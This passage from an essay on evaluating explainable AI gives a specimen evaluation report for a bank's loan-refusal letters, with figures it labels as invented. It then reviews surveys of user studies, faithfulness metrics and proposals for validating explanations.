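*Transparent AI* (2025) offers a broader template, with sections for stakeholder assessment and legal compliance. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers one for AI evaluations of every kind, with well-known benchmarks as its worked examples. A bank could use either template for the general details but would still have to add specific ones, such as the replacement value.

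### A specimen report

Here is an example of a short report for the bank's refusal letters, with all figures invented. The letter names the two factors that most lowered the applicant's score, according to a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with a reference profile.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Changing the two named factors to their reference values would raise the model's score more than changing any other two |
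| User and action | Refused applicants deciding what to work on before they reapply |
| Settings | Eight factors; all 256 mixtures of the applicant's profile and the reference. Reference: average of applicants who scored 0.50 to 0.52. With the average of all applicants instead, 23% of letters would name at least one different factor |
| Replacement step alone | 6% of the mixtures combine values that never occur together in the bank's records |
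| Calculation alone | Correct on 20 handmade models with known answers |
| Letter alone | 94 of 100 readers could name both factors afterwards |
| Whole explainer | 1,000 refusals. The letter named the best of the 28 possible pairs in 912 cases (91%). Always naming income and card debt: 41%. A random pair: 4%. Pass mark, set in advance: 90% |
| User test | 300 members of the public in three equal groups. Each chose which of two changes would raise an imaginary applicant's score more. Correct: 74% with the real reasons, 52% with a placebo, 51% with no reasons |
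| Failures | In 61 of the 88 wrong letters, two factors lowered the score only in combination |
| Not tested | Real applicants, refusals by loan officers, success of later applications |

The report gives enough detail for a reader to disagree with the bank. For example, the explainer only just passed, and with 1,000 refusals the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be slightly below 90%. The content of the reasons seems to have helped people, since the share who answered correctly was 22 percentage points higher than with a placebo (95% interval: 9 to 35 points). But the people tested were not refused applicants, and the bank can't claim that its letters help anyone get a loan. Even an applicant who changes both factors might still score below 0.50.

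The failures also point to a better method. The 256 mixtures already include every case in which exactly two factors take their reference values, so the bank could look up the best pair without running the model again. The letters would then satisfy the claim every time. The bank might have missed this if it had reported only an average faithfulness score.

### How many papers test explanations with people

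For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, only 253 of which had certain terms for human testing in the title or abstract. They read those 253 papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested their explanations with people.

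Moshkovitz and colleagues got a much higher figure. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included user studies and 56% included faithfulness tests. 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve.

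The two shares of papers with user studies differ mainly because the researchers searched for them differently. Suh and colleagues required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The word "study" wasn't on the list, so their search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". It would also have missed papers that described their experiments only in the main text. The 0.7% is therefore closer to a lower bound than an estimate. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%, but an error of that size is plausible.

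The 11% is also uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, an error rate of 12%, which is as large as the share they were trying to measure. Because the 25 checks were spread over 20 questions, they are little help in judging the accuracy of the answers on user studies. The model also recorded what papers claimed to do, not whether they did it well. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. When they repeated the analysis for one conference on computer vision and one on language processing, about a fifth of the papers had user studies.

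An older review of 300 papers from top AI conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, also found user evaluations in about one in five. A third of those papers offered only anecdotal evidence. The share of papers with user studies therefore probably depends a lot on the venue, but none of these surveys found that such studies are the norm.

Reviews of a single field can check papers more closely. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) examined 371 studies and found that 178 (48%) reported no validation of their explanations. Among the other 193, the most common approach was to ask experts or users. Only 10 relied on quantitative metrics, although 74 mixed several approaches. Only 65 of the 371 studies shared their code.

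The 52% with some validation is far higher than 0.7% or 11%, but it covers much more than user studies. It may also be weak evidence of faithfulness, because experts who approve of a heatmap have judged only its plausibility.

### Weaknesses of the user studies that exist

Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers that included user studies. That is almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, another sign that Suh's search missed a lot, though the two collections may cover different publications. Most of the 607 couldn't be reproduced, didn't discuss their limitations, or lacked a baseline or placebo group. In most, the participants and setting also had little resemblance to the real users and the setting where they would use the explanations.

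Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many studies simply asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. Participants could do either without learning anything about the model.

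Medical user studies tend to be small. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review in which user studies had an average of 8.3 participants and a maximum of 21. If six of eight doctors prefer a new explanation, that is weak evidence that doctors in general prefer it, because a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time if each doctor chose by tossing a coin.

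### What people do in their own projects

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Fifteen of them (44.1%) said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which mostly tests plausibility. Twelve had used a quantitative metric and four had run a user study. Eight had not evaluated correctness, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched their expectations.

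The respondents often chose a method for convenience. About half said their method was easy to implement or well documented, nearly half said it was popular, and 29% mentioned rigorous research. Even so, 44% said that explanations had helped significantly with their goals. They may be right, but few of them had run a test that could have shown they were wrong.

The survey was small, and 71% of the respondents worked in academia, so it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Even in a random sample of this size, a result of 44% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also go beyond their data when they say that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. They asked respondents how they evaluated explanations, but not why they avoided the alternatives. Some may not have known that the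 metrics existed.

### Many metrics and few pass marks

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups. Eight of the groups each came from a single publication, while 119 publications proposed some way of comparing explanations with a known answer or with human annotations.

Few of the metrics have a threshold for what counts as good. If an explainer gets an insertion area of 0.60 and a random ranking of the pixels gets 0.58 on the same images, the explainer is only slightly better than random. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with simple or random ones when no threshold exists. The specimen report does this with the random pair and the fixed pair. The fixed pair is the harder test, because the bank could print the same two reasons in every letter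 without using an explainer.

The metrics also cover some types of explanation much better than others. Published work directly supports using 25 of the 41 groups for feature attributions, but only 6 for concept-based explanations and 2 for explanations in ordinary language. Dembinsky and colleagues think many of the other metrics could be adapted, but nobody seems to have tried most of them.

This is a poor match for current research. Of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% were mainly about concept-based explanations, a category that includes sparse autoencoders, compared with 18% about feature attributions. Researchers have since developed more tests for sparse autoencoders, and the review's last database search was in January 2025, so the mismatch may now be smaller. Still, someone evaluating a written explanation has far fewer established tests to choose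 from than someone evaluating a heatmap.

### Disagreement about the remedy

Pičulin and colleagues want better user studies, more recognition for researchers who run them, and less reliance on automated metrics. They argue that explanations are meant to serve people and society, so only studies with people can show their value. Lago and colleagues instead want a framework that reduces the need for user studies, because experts' time is scarce.

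Moshkovitz and colleagues would start with definitions. Like Haufe and colleagues, they think researchers have developed methods before deciding what the methods are for, but they don't require a definition to be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what the explanation explains and to whom. They treat the counterfactual explanation as the example to follow because it has a precise goal. They acknowledge that an explanation can meet such a definition and still be useless, for instance if an applicant would have to be younger to act on it.

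One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because their models' predictions kept getting more accurate. Explanation researchers have no comparable signal, so they can't rely on trial and error to eliminate bad methods. This is a good reply, but it is at least as strong an argument for better measurement as for better definitions.

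For measurement, they propose "task-grounded objective evaluation". Researchers would test whether a metric predicts how well people do on a particular task and, if it does, use it as a cheaper substitute for some of the later user studies on that task. This would address the main weakness of automated metrics while still requiring evidence from people at some stage, as Pičulin and colleagues argue is necessary.

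It would also be expensive to set up. Suppose a retailer wanted to validate a faithfulness metric with the three explainers from the fraud trials. A meaningless metric would rank three explainers the same way as the analysts' results one time in six. With five explainers, the chance would fall to one in 120, but the retailer would have to test two more explainers with its analysts. It could instead check whether individual explanations with better scores led to better decisions, which would give hundreds of data points from one trial. But difficult orders might produce both low scores and bad decisions, so the metric could appear to work even if the explanations had no effect. And if developers then optimised their explainers for the metric, the retailer would have to validate it again.

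The proposals conflict less than they seem to, because validating a metric requires the kind of user study that Pičulin and colleagues want, and that study needs a defined task. The proposals differ mainly in where to spend limited time and money. For a single system like the bank's letters, one good user study is probably a better investment than validating a metric. Validation makes more sense for a task that many developers share, such as explaining chest X-rays, because they could all use the result.

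Better reporting would take much less effort than any of this, but asking for it may not be enough. Eleven of the papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed cited a well-known 2017 article that criticised the lack of testing with people. Six of the eleven included a human evaluation, about the same proportion as in the whole group. Eleven papers are too few to prove much, but they give some support to Gipiškis and Kurasova's suggestion that conferences add the card to their reproducibility checklists and have reviewers check that authors have filled it in properly.
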